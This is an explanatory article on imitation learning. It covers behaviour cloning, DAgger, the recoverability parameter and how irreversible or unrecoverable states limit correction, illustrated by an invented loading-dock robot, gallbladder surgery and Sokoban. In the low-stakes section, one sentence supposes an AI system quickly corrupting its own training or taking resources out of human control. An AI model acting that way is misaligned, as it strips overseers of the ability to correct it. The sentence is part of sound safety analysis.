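# Irreversible states and the limits of correcting cloned policies after their mistakes

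## Cloned policies, expert corrections and unrecoverable states

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone doing it well. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Researchers call the demonstrator the expert, whether a person or another controller. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to the action it takes.

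Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. An engineer records pairs of observations and actions while an expert works, then trains a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the observation. If the model outputs probabilities, training raises the probability it assigns to the expert's actions. The resulting model, called a cloned policy, is trained without a reward signal or trial and error, and it need not act in the world until it is deployed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call behaviour cloning the dominant way of learning from fixed recordings, and list robotics, self-driving cars and text generation among the uses of imitation learning.

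The usual remedy for a cloned policy's mistakes is interactive correction, in which the policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for the states it reaches, and the policy is retrained. This is a good method, supported by theory and fifteen years of practice, but it assumes that the machine and everyone near it will survive the mistake.

### A robot on a loading dock

In an invented example, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, a robot carries goods along a loading dock with an open edge. The expert is a driver who has steered the robot along the route many times by remote control, and the robot now runs on a policy cloned from those trips.

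The robot moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It makes a decision every 0.1 s, so it travels 10 cm between decisions. A trip lasts 20 seconds, or 200 decisions. The policy departs from the expert's action once in 1,000 decisions, and one departure in 50 takes the robot over the edge. After any other departure, the robot is still on the dock, perhaps a little out of line, and the driver could steer it back.

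An agreement rate of 99.9% would please most people who train classifiers. Whether it should please the owner of the dock is another matter.

### Why a small error leads to states the expert never showed

Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same source as its training data. This is roughly true for a program that labels photographs, because a wrong label on one picture doesn't change the next one. A robot's errors, however, change its next input. Suppose the dock robot steers a few centimetres too far towards the edge. Its camera now shows the edge closer than in any recording, because the driver always kept to the middle. The policy has no example of steering back from there, so a second error is more likely than the first, and it takes the robot even further from the situations in the recordings. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the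 same sequence for robot arms.

This mismatch between the training states and the states the policy meets when it acts is called distribution shift. Let ℓ(s, π) be the loss of policy π in state s, meaning how badly its action there differs from the expert's. Cloning minimises the average of ℓ(s, π) over states from the expert's trips, but performance in use depends on the average over states from the policy's own trips, and an engineer can sample those states only by letting the policy drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions. The dock robot's constant error rate is therefore optimistic, since a real policy's rate would tend to climb after the first departure.

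Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the problem, because those recordings come from the expert too. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. Drivers who are braking at one instant are nearly always braking at the next, so a policy that predicts the current action from the previous one scores very well on recorded drives. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the input to the next decision, which makes the car brake again. Spencer and colleagues argue that this is ordinary distribution shift, made worse by the direct loop from action to input, and not, as other researchers had proposed, a result of the model confusing correlation with cause.

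More recordings of the same kind do not necessarily help. When Ross and colleagues cloned an expert planning program that played the platform game Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so no amount of its play showed how to get unstuck.

Cloning can still work, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the model can represent the expert's rule exactly and data are plentiful, the error can fall to zero, leaving nothing to compound. They found that plain cloning solved the benchmarks then in common use. If the model cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every state the policy will reach, a simulator and the original recordings can be enough to correct for the shift. The hard case combines an imperfect model with states that the expert never visits.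 Here, they argue, the expert has to be consulted again about the states the policy actually reached. A dock robot near the edge is an example of the hard case, since sensible drivers stay away from the edge.

### DAgger, step by step

The standard procedure for going back to the expert is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It runs as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
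2. The policy performs the task itself, while the system records every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The engineer pools the new pairs with all the earlier ones.
5. The engineer trains a new policy on the whole pool and returns to step 2.

Over the rounds, the pool fills with situations caused by the policy's own errors, each paired with a way to recover. After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

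In step 3 the expert labels but does not necessarily steer. The general version of the algorithm uses the expert's action a fraction β of the time during step 2, with β starting at 1 in the first round and shrinking towards zero. The simplest version sets β to zero after the first round, so from then on the policy steers and the expert only labels. Ross and colleagues report that this often works best. Spencer and colleagues point out that it is awkward for people, because a human labelling live has to produce fast steering commands that have no effect on the machine.

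Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 labelled images. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were so alike. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

When the kart did fall, the game put it back in the centre of the track. The falls of the early rounds therefore did no harm, and the states just before them were among the most useful the expert could label. On the dock, a comparable early round ends with the robot on the ground below. The recording could still be used to train the next robot, but it wouldn't help this one or anyone standing underneath. The theory captures this difference with the recoverability parameter μ, the largest increase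 in total loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's guarantee is good when μ is small.

DAgger and its descendants remain in everyday use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls DAgger a standard method and applies a variant, HG-DAgger, in which the expert takes the controls when the policy struggles. Gao and colleagues also describe ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help in novel or risky states. Both variants need a handover trigger, a rule for when control passes to a person. Roboticists can also limit compounding errors by executing a longer run of actions each time they query the policy, which leaves fewer decisions to go wrong. On the dock, this would also mean covering more ground between observations of the edge.

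### Irreversible actions and unrecoverable states

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect, whether or not the effect is bad. A state is unrecoverable if even the expert can no longer reach an acceptable outcome from it. People often confuse the two, and a safety rule based on that confusion will forbid the wrong actions.

Surgeons routinely take irreversible actions. To remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, the surgeon clips and then cuts the cystic duct, the small tube that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The cut is meant to be permanent. American surgeons perform this operation between 300,000 and 750,000 times a year, according to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025).

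Cutting the cystic duct is a routine part of removing a gallbladder, but if the surgeon mistakes the nearby common bile duct for it and cuts that instead, the patient may face complex reconstruction, recurrent infection and a shorter life, according to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*. Abdallah and colleagues put major bile duct injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, and cite studies that trace 71–97% of injuries to misread anatomy. The standard precaution is therefore to clear away tissue until the surgeon can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, then pause to confirm this before cutting.

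Whether a patient with a divided bile duct is in an unrecoverable state depends on which outcomes count as acceptable, since surgeons can attempt a repair. A designer has to decide this before any algorithm can use the answer. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses reward as the criterion. A one-way passage into a new region of states does no harm if the best long-run reward available there is as high as before. The thesis reserves the word "irrecoverable" for environments where such a passage lowers the best available long-run reward.

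A system can enter an unrecoverable state before any failure is visible. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a curb, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a robot that has stumbled too far to recover but has not yet hit the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) formally defines a state as irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. None of the actions leading to such a state may look irreversible on its own, since the driver could have lifted off the accelerator at any moment before the car was too close to the curb to stop.

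That formal version is based on what a perfect controller could do. A definition based on the expert counts more states as unrecoverable, because a driver with human reactions will fail to recover from some states that a perfect controller could handle. The point of no return is the last moment at which a given responder can still prevent an unrecoverable state. It comes sooner for a person who must first notice the trouble than for a brake that is already closing. The dock robot can pass this point while all its wheels are still on the concrete.

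Cloned policies have already made surgical cuts in the laboratory. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that did the clipping and cutting on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, outside the body and with no human intervention. Its training set held about 18,000 demonstrations. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) explains that in some of these, the demonstrators deliberately put the robot into a failure, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then showed how to recover. This works well against distribution shift when the error is recoverable. In one filmed run, the clip applier went for both tubes, and the system's higher-level policy redirected it to one before the irreversible step. But nobody can demonstrate how to carry on after wrongly severing a duct as if it were still whole. Eight successes out of eight are also statistically compatible,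 at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 31%, so the result does not yet show that the robot can match a surgeon's 0.1%.

### The stages of staged autonomy

If the expert cannot repair certain errors afterwards, a designer can at least delay when the policy is able to make them. Staged autonomy does this by starting the system with no control and giving it more authority as evidence accumulates. Schemes name the stages differently and divide them more or less finely, but in most the system first watches, then predicts, then acts under limits, and finally acts alone.

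While it watches, the system takes in what the expert sees and does but outputs nothing. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a framework for AI agents in professional work, calls this tier "observe-only". The dock robot's equivalent is the period when the driver steers every trip and the robot only records.

Next, the system logs the action it would have taken at each decision while the robot executes the expert's, so a bad prediction is recorded but not acted on. Engineers call this shadow mode, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after offline tests, simulator tests and replay in a digital copy of the system. Hospitals do something similar with forecasts. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months of 2024.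 Clinicians did not see the predictions, which the researchers stored and compared with what happened.

Acting under limits is the first stage at which the policy can do damage. The limits can restrict where, how fast and how often it acts, or require someone's approval. Weber and Taneja have a person approve each output before it takes effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* prescribes a "canary" deployment, a small and guarded share of the real work, and delays full deployment until engineers have tested a way to reverse it. The dock robot might be limited to half speed on the inner half of the dock. The driver would hold a stop button, and a component called a shield would check each proposed action before execution and replace any it judged unsafe.

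At the last stage, the robot makes all 200 decisions of a trip without anyone approving them. Systems that act alone are usually still monitored. Weber and Taneja keep monitoring their agent at the top tier and automatically demote it if its work deteriorates. Some designers do not offer this stage. The scheme for clinical AI in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) moves from monitoring to recommending to limited direct action, and even its highest level restricts the system to defined uses under continued human supervision.

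## When correcting a policy after it acts stops working

Staged autonomy is slow and takes up a lot of an expert's time, so if the policy's mistakes are tolerable, the designer should probably let it make them and correct them afterwards. This interactive correction can fail in two ways. The finished policy may be no better than a cloned one, because the expert has no way to recover from an error. Training may also wreck several robots, even if the finished policy is excellent.

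### How μ enters the guarantees

Suppose the policy takes action a in state s, and the expert then makes every remaining decision of the trip. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total cost from that moment to the end of the trip, and π\*(s) for the action the expert would have taken. The price of the one wrong action is the difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s, π\*(s)). The recoverability parameter is the highest such price anywhere in the task:

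μ = max [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, π\*(s)) ], over all states, actions and moments in the trip.

Foster and colleagues define μ with rewards instead of costs, which reverses the subtraction. Ross and colleagues call this quantity u and take the maximum only over states the policy can reach.

Suppose each decision on the dock has a loss of 0 if the robot is where it should be and 1 if it isn't. If the robot steers slightly wrong in the middle of the dock, the driver might need three decisions to straighten it out, so the mistake adds a loss of 3. If the robot goes over the edge with 150 decisions left, the driver can't recover it, and the mistake adds a loss of 150. The worst case is a fall at the start of a trip, which leaves the robot out of place for all 200 decisions. Since μ is the maximum added loss, it is about 200.

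Ross and colleagues consider a trip of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. They show that if a cloned policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the expert's trips, its extra cost is at most T²ε. The chance that it departs from the expert at some point is at most Tε, and the bound assumes that any departure adds the maximum cost of a whole trip, T.

DAgger trains the policy to disagree rarely with the expert on the policy's own trips. If the rate of disagreement is ε, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. The bound comes from considering trips in which the policy makes the first few decisions and the expert makes the rest. Letting the policy make one more decision changes the expected cost only if the two disagree there, and then by at most u. Going from no decisions to all T therefore adds at most uTε.

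This second bound applies to a policy that already has a low error rate on its own trips. Gao and colleagues point out that DAgger's guarantees depend on a suitable learning algorithm and an achievable loss in the states the policy visits, and do not ensure good performance from a finite amount of data.

### Three small decision problems

Spencer and colleagues illustrate the effect of μ with three small problems. Each has one good state with no penalty and other states with a penalty of 1 per decision. The expert always stays in the good state or heads back towards it. Returning to the good state takes one decision in the first problem, takes k decisions in the second, and is impossible in the third. For 200 decisions and an error rate of 0.001, the bounds are as follows.

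| Way back to the good state | u | Cloning, T²ε | DAgger, uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 40 | 0.2 |
| k decisions | k | 40 | 0.2k |
| None | 200 | 40 | 40 |

The last two columns are upper limits on the expected number of decisions, out of 200, that the policy makes in a bad state. If the expert needs ten decisions to recover, DAgger's limit is 2, still one-twentieth of cloning's. If the expert can never recover, DAgger's limit is no lower than cloning's.

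An expected loss of 40 is the worst case. If a policy errs at a constant rate of 1 in 1,000 and can never recover from an error, it spends an average of about 19 decisions per trip in the bad state. The loss reaches 40 only if the errors come as early as possible. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem called Cliff, in which one mistake puts the policy in a state it can never leave. Suppose the policy has a 20% chance of falling off the cliff at the first decision and makes no errors after that. Its error rate averaged over 200 decisions is still 0.001, but its expected loss is 20% of 200, or 40. Measuring the error on the policy's own trips would not expose the problem, because a policy at the bottom of the cliff can easily agree with the expert about what to do there.

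Swamy and colleagues also prove a lower bound. In some problems with an inescapable state of this kind, an error rate of κ in a single state leads to a loss on the order of κT², even if the learner can query an expert. To bring the loss down to the order of κT, the policy's error rate must fall to the order of κ/T. For a trip of 200 decisions, this means about 1 error in 200,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and doubling the trip's length would halve the permitted rate. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), cloning can do even worse when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, because its errors can then grow exponentially with T.

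### Reading μ correctly

A large μ removes DAgger's guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the policy will do badly. Only one in 50 of the dock robot's departures takes it over the edge. Each trip therefore has a 0.4% chance of a fall, and a fall leaves about 100 decisions unfinished on average, so the robot loses about 0.4 decisions per trip to falls. The bound is a hundred times higher because it is calculated as if every departure were the worst one.

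A small μ can also be misleading. Engineers often score a cloned policy by how often it disagrees with the expert. If they also use that score as the cost that defines μ, μ can never exceed 1, because one wrong action counts as one disagreement and the expert adds none after taking over. By that measure the dock would look perfectly recoverable. Spencer and colleagues make recoverability a fundamental requirement when the cost comes from the task itself, since the best action may be useless after an initial mistake.

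These proofs cap even a cost taken from the task at 1 per decision, so the worst accident on the dock has a total cost of 200, the same as parking the robot in the wrong place for the whole trip. That total may be reasonable for a dropped parcel, but it is too low for a robot that lands on someone. If a designer puts the real cost of that accident into μ, μ will be far above T and the bound will be correspondingly weaker.

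Swamy and colleagues give a condition that a designer can check in a simulator. The policy takes an arbitrary wrong action, and the expert then makes the next H − 1 decisions. The task is recoverable within H decisions if the robot is then as likely to be in any given state as it would be if the expert had made all H. If some wrong actions fail this test however large H is, the designer has a reason not to rely on correction.

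Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *How to Guide Your Learner* that tasks where risk matters often fail to meet the small-μ assumption, which requires every wrong action to do little harm. In their method, the expert takes over whenever the harm from the policy's intended action would exceed a set threshold. This removes μ from the bound, but their best result assumes that very harmful mistakes are exponentially rare. The method also requires someone to judge how harmful an action will be before the policy takes it.

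### Paying for a label with a fall

All the bounds so far compare finished policies, but DAgger produces a finished policy by letting unfinished ones act. *ASkDAgger* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, identifies this as a safety problem. As in the kart race, the most useful labels are for the states just before a fall, but on the dock, collecting each one requires a real fall.

A designer can estimate in advance how many falls to expect by multiplying the number of trips, the decisions per trip, the rate of departures per decision and the share of departures that are unrecoverable. For one trip on the dock, this gives 1 × 200 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.004 falls. A thousand trips would bring four falls on average, and the chance of completing them all without a fall is below 2%.

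Ross and colleagues ran DAgger in their racing-kart test for 20 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. A dock trip yields 200 labels, so the same schedule would take 100 trips rather than a thousand, with 0.4 expected falls and about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one robot. These risk estimates are probably too low, because the policies in the early rounds make more errors. In the theory, the required number of rounds also rises with u, so the guarantee requires the most practice in tasks where a single error does the most harm. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT if each round supplies unlimited data, and to u²T² in the version for finite data.

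Learning from near misses may reduce the number of falls. Forty-nine departures in 50 leave the robot on the dock, and the labels from those trips could teach it to steer back before it reaches the fatal state. If every 100 trips of correction halved the fall rate, the expected total would be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 and so on, which never exceeds 0.8 falls however long the programme runs. At the original rate, the robot would fall four times per thousand trips on average. But the owner would have to run the trips to find out whether the rate was halving.

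In some tasks, near misses don't help. Li and Zhang (2024) construct one in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, in which an agent travels along the edge of a cliff. Every state on the edge has one right action and many wrong ones, and any wrong action drops the agent to the bottom for the rest of the trip. In their version of DAgger, the expert labels one randomly chosen state per trip. An early policy falls almost at once, so the chosen state is nearly always at the bottom. Their proof implies that, with trips of 100 decisions, the expert labels a new cliff-edge state on at most one trip in 50, on average. Even if the expert labelled every state of every trip, each fall would add only about one new label.

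### The assumption that the world can start again

Li and Zhang can use a learner that falls hundreds of times because they explicitly assume that acting in the environment carries no penalty. Proofs about DAgger usually make a similar assumption less openly, by dividing experience into trips and starting each one afresh, whatever happened on the last. Because damage never carries over to the next trip, μ cannot exceed the cost of a single trip in these proofs.

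The assumption holds in a simulator, where the engineer can put the robot back on the dock after every fall, as the racing game did with the kart. The resulting policy is only as good as the simulator's model of the edge, including how the wheels behave on wet concrete. The assumption also holds for software that acts on a disposable copy of a system, as long as nothing it does can affect the original.

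The assumption that a robot can restart after a mistake can hold approximately for cheap hardware. If a fall destroys only a $5,000 robot, the four falls in a thousand trips cost $20,000, and the owner may well think the policy is worth the money. But a restart has to undo everything the accident did. A new robot doesn't restore a crushed foot, and a surgical team can't start again with the same patient. For such tasks, the owner can let the policy make its dangerous mistakes in simulation and save interactive correction on the real dock for errors the driver can still fix.

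### Low stakes and the retraining delay

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, have a more general condition for when correcting mistakes afterwards is enough. It is enough in situations they call low-stakes, where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts.

In the formal version, ρ is the most that the choice of a single output can change the expected value of everything that follows, if the system behaves well from then on. It closely resembles μ, with a well-behaved system in place of the expert. The retraining delay, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaved well throughout, to order ρk√T, where T counts every decision in the system's working life instead of those in one trip.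 Standard learning methods achieve the √T growth if the loss function is convex. For neural networks, the argument is a reasonable analogy and not a proof.

The product ρk is the damage the system can do before it is retrained. Suppose ten dock robots share one policy, each makes 100 trips a day, and the engineers retrain the policy overnight. The robots make 1,000 trips before anyone can correct the policy, and four robots can be expected to fall. Retraining after every trip would cut k by a factor of 1,000, but it would not change ρ or prevent the first fall.

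For AI systems in general, low stakes also require that no system can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control, because later data would then come too late to correct it. A long sequence of decisions can be unsafe even when the stakes of each one are low, because the situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that the people in charge do not understand.

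If the total loss over T decisions is of order √T, making a hundred times as many decisions increases the total tenfold and cuts the average loss per decision to a tenth. That average is a good measure for a spelling corrector, but not for a robot near an edge, which may not be able to recover from a single fall.

Suppose the dock owner replaces each fallen robot, and learning reduces the chance of a fall on the nth trip to 0.004/√n. By the millionth trip, the chance is down to 4 in a million, but the expected total is about eight falls and keeps rising without limit. If the chance were 0.004/n² instead, the expected total over all trips would be less than 0.007. The average number of falls per trip goes to zero in both cases, but the total stays small only in the second.

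When an accident cannot be undone, the designer needs a limit on the total loss. Some proofs of such limits exist for learners that ask for help before acting. The ρk√T target is not enough, because if ρ is the value of everything the owner has, it would allow the owner to lose all of it many times over.

### The case for plain cloning

The T²ε bound makes cloning look hopeless for long tasks, but Foster and colleagues show that this is too gloomy. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, the common form of training in which the model learns to give the expert's actions a high probability. Suppose that a trip earns at most R in total, that the model can represent |Π| different policies, including the expert's, and that the expert has no randomness. After training on n recorded trips, the policy's expected shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

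8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

This formula does not include the number of decisions, T. If each decision can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

The proof considers whole trips rather than single steps. The policy and the expert are in the same situation until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree during a trip is the same whichever one is driving. The shift between training states and the policy's own states therefore does not increase that chance. Foster and colleagues then count the full R against any trip with a disagreement, as if the policy could never recover from a mistake, so their bound does not need a small μ.

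In the dock example, let a trip earn 1 if the robot stays on the dock and 0 if it falls, and suppose it never falls under the driver's control. For a model that can represent a million policies, the bound on the chance of a fall is about 140/n at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing at most 0.004 falls per trip would take about 35,000 recorded trips, or 194 hours of driving. Guaranteeing at most one fall per million trips would take about 140 million recorded trips. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so it would need even more trips for the same guarantee. But the driver controls the robot throughout data collection, so the robot doesn't have to fall to produce the data.

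Foster and colleagues also prove that questioning an expert need not improve on this. For any learning method, interactive or not, they construct a task in which the shortfall is at least proportional to T/n, even though μ is only 1. DAgger can still help if the model learns separate parameters for each step of the trip, but hardly anyone builds models that way.

Foster and colleagues' results are consistent with Swamy and colleagues' lower bound, which takes the error rate as fixed and derives the damage from it. Foster and colleagues ask how fast the damage falls as recordings accumulate, if the model can match the expert perfectly. In their experiments, they ensured this by giving the imitator the expert's neural-network architecture. The imitator's shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the task on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing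 brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

A human driver does not always steer the same way in the same place. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert acts partly at random, the required number of recordings can rise back to the order of T², though a condition much like a small μ lowers it again. A human driver also does not share the robot's architecture, so the model may be unable to represent the driver's policy exactly. If even the best policy the model can represent disagrees with the expert at some fixed rate, the basic form of cloning again suffers a loss that grows with T² when each decision can earn up to 1. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the logarithmic loss also gives worse results on longer tasks when the model cannot represent the expert.

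When a learner cannot copy the expert everywhere, the usual advice is to let the policy act. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that such a learner has to make some mistakes and needs interaction to find out which ones are serious. This is good advice for a task with restarts, but a robot on a real dock would have to go over the edge to learn that doing so is a serious mistake.

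### When interaction does no harm, and when it helps

Li and Zhang prove, without any assumption about μ, that one variant of DAgger matches the guarantee for cloning. The expert labels N whole trips made by the policy, and the shortfall is at most 2R × (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N, where B is the number of policies the model can represent. As in Foster and colleagues' result, the expert must be deterministic and one of those B policies.

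Interaction is no worse than cloning in the number of labelled trips it needs, but it changes who drives. In cloning, the expert drives all N trips. In the DAgger variant, the unfinished policy drives them, and at the dock robot's error rate, 1,000 trips would again mean four falls off the dock. If the two methods offer the same guarantee, cloning is the better choice because it avoids these falls.

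Interaction has a clearer advantage when errors are easy to repair. Li and Zhang consider an expert who charges for each labelled state instead of each trip. If a label given on request costs C times as much as a recorded one, their version of DAgger has a better guarantee than cloning as long as C is well below R/μ. When μ is as large as R, that ratio is 1, and the guarantee is no better than cloning's because a requested label costs at least as much as a recorded one. In simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 decisions, where falling over carries no penalty, their method equalled or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

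Foster and colleagues give a two-decision example of where the benefit can come from. The expert's first move is complicated and partly random, so cloning needs a great many recordings to copy it. Instead of copying the first move, DAgger learns to repair the result at the second, which is much easier. This advantage disappears if the result cannot be repaired.

Li and Zhang's cliff task also shows how recordings and interaction can teach different parts of a task. Besides the edge, it contains a safe slope and a rest area. An agent that makes a wrong move on the slope ends up in the rest area and stays there until it learns the way out. The expert never enters the rest area, so cloning cannot teach the way out, and a policy trained by interaction alone keeps falling off the cliff before reaching the rest area. Li and Zhang therefore start with enough of the expert's recordings to cover the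 edge, and only then use interaction. They prove that three requested labels are then enough to match the expert with a probability of at least one half.

The policy learns from the recordings how to act where a mistake can't be undone, and learns the rest through interaction, where a mistake only wastes time. But this method depends on an expert who drives near the edge. The dock driver keeps to the middle, so the recordings are missing the states in which the robot most needs to be right, and the designer has to find those states some other way.

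## Finding the unrecoverable states before the policy reaches them

To keep a policy out of unrecoverable states, a designer needs to identify them before the policy has any control. The designer first decides which outcomes count as acceptable, as with the divided bile duct, and then who would have to carry out the recovery.

### Unrecoverable for whom

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. A box in a corner is stuck permanently, as *PACE* (2026) explains, and unless that corner is a marked square, no player can finish the level. A player can sometimes undo a push against a wall. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) shows a position where this takes a detour of at least 17 moves. A good planner would find the detour, but a policy cloned from players who never made that push probably wouldn't, and would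 be as stuck as if the box were in a corner.

Grinsztajn and colleagues define the reversibility of an action a in state s in two ways. For a fixed policy π, it is the probability that π returns to s within K steps of taking a. Without a fixed policy, it is the highest such probability that any policy could achieve. To map unrecoverable states instead, a designer can replace "returns to s" with "reaches an acceptable outcome" and draw separate maps for the cloned policy, the expert and the best possible controller.

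The expert may be able to recover from states that the policy can't, and vice versa. The dock driver can steer back from places the policy has never seen, while the policy makes a decision every 0.1 s and might correct a skid that is too quick for the driver. The map of unrecoverable states should therefore be based on the abilities of whoever will have to respond.

### Asking people, and testing the expert in a simulator

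Hazard analysis is the method that takes the least effort. People who know the dock walk along it and list what could go badly wrong, what would lead to it and who could still prevent it. Their list would include the open edge, the gap between the dock and a lorry, and the person who sometimes stands below. This takes perhaps a few days and no accidents. But it covers only what somebody thinks of, and it produces warnings such as "too close to the edge" without giving a distance. Ahmed and Begum (2026) object in *TAIL-Safe* that failure knowledge supplied by people does not transfer well to other tasks. For a single task with one very bad outcome, poor transfer matters little.

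The engineer can get the missing numbers from a simulator by placing the robot at various distances from the edge, with various headings and speeds, letting the driver take over, and recording whether the robot stays on the dock. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of test tasks for robot learning, checks recoverability by saving and restoring simulator states, which can't be done with a real robot.

*Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) gives a labelling rule for a related problem, in which one AI model learns from another, its teacher. The teacher makes several attempts to continue from just after an error, and the same number from just before it. If at least 50% of the attempts from after the error succeed, the state is recoverable. If at most 25% succeed, but at least 50% of the attempts from before the error do, the error was irreversible but avoidable. All other cases are ambiguous.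 The attempts from before the error are a useful control because they separate errors that ruined the task from tasks that were too hard anyway.

The 50% threshold would be far too low for the dock, where a state would count as recoverable even if the driver lost the robot in half the attempts. To show at 95% confidence that the driver recovers at least 99% of the time from a given state, the engineer needs about 300 attempts with no failures. For 1,000 starting states and ten seconds per attempt, that is more than 800 hours of driving. The engineer can save time by testing only states near the suspected boundary. The results will still overstate the driver's ability to recover, because the driver knows in the simulator that something is about to go wrong.

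### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from unlabeled recordings. If one state always comes before another, there may be no way back from the second to the first. They take pairs of observations from the same recording, shuffle each pair and train a neural network to predict which came first. When the network's predicted probability for one order is close to 1, the method treats the step as irreversible.

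For an action that leads from s to s′, the network estimates the probability that s comes after s′ when both appear in a recording. This probability is about 0.5 if the agent goes back and forth between them, and 0 if it never returns to s. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that it is at least half the policy's true chance of returning, so a value near zero shows that this policy rarely returns to s.

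We can draw conclusions about every possible controller only if the recorded policy occasionally tries every action. If it takes each action with probability at least ρ, any step that some controller can reverse within K moves has a value of at least ρ^K/2. For a Sokoban player who picks one of four possible moves at random a tenth of the time, ρ is 0.025. With K = 17, the lower bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. No network can estimate probabilities that precisely, so the theorem can't distinguish the 17-move detour from the corner.

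The method works much better in practice than this guarantee implies. In Sokoban, the estimates matched the truth closely, and an agent penalised for irreversible moves learned to solve every level in a set of 1,000. In a small grid world where walking on grass spoils it, a filter rejected actions with an estimated reversibility below 0.2, and a new agent learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass. But the filter had learned from recordings of an agent that moved at random and had presumably spoiled much of the grass.

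An expert's recordings are poorly suited to this method. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one place before another, the network will tend to treat the step between them as irreversible even if it isn't. If a driver always goes from the store to the lorry, every metre of the route will look irreversible. The recordings also never show a robot lying below the dock, so the network has no examples of that unrecoverable state.

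Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, add that the network compares only observations within a fixed time window, so it misses ways back that take longer. Their alternative records, for each action in each state, how often the agent returns within K steps. In a simulated cliff-walking game, their full method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Their tests show that the critical component is a rollback, which returns the agent to its position before a bad move. A rollback like this is impossible on a real dock.

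### PAINT and its labels

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train a classifier on a person's answers instead. Their method, PAINT, is for agents that learn by trial and error and need to call someone when they are stuck. They tested it in four simulated environments:

- a maze with trenches that the agent can fall into but not leave
- a table on which the agent can drop a mug out of its own reach
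- a peg that can fall off a table
- a running robot, the "cheetah", that can flip onto its back

A person can put the mug back, so these states are unrecoverable for the robot but not for its supervisor.

When the person resets the environment, they also label the states the agent has just passed through as recoverable or unrecoverable. Once the agent reaches an unrecoverable state, every later state is also unrecoverable, so the person only has to find the first one. They check the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a dock trip of 200 states, this takes about 8 labels instead of 200.

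PAINT still needed 1,021 labels for the mug, 2,083 for the peg, 3,260 for the maze and 8,748 for the cheetah. For the mug task, Xie and colleagues also supplied 1,000 randomly generated irreversible states at the start. In a later test on the maze, they requested labels only where the classifier's predictions were uncertain, and fewer than 100 labels were enough.

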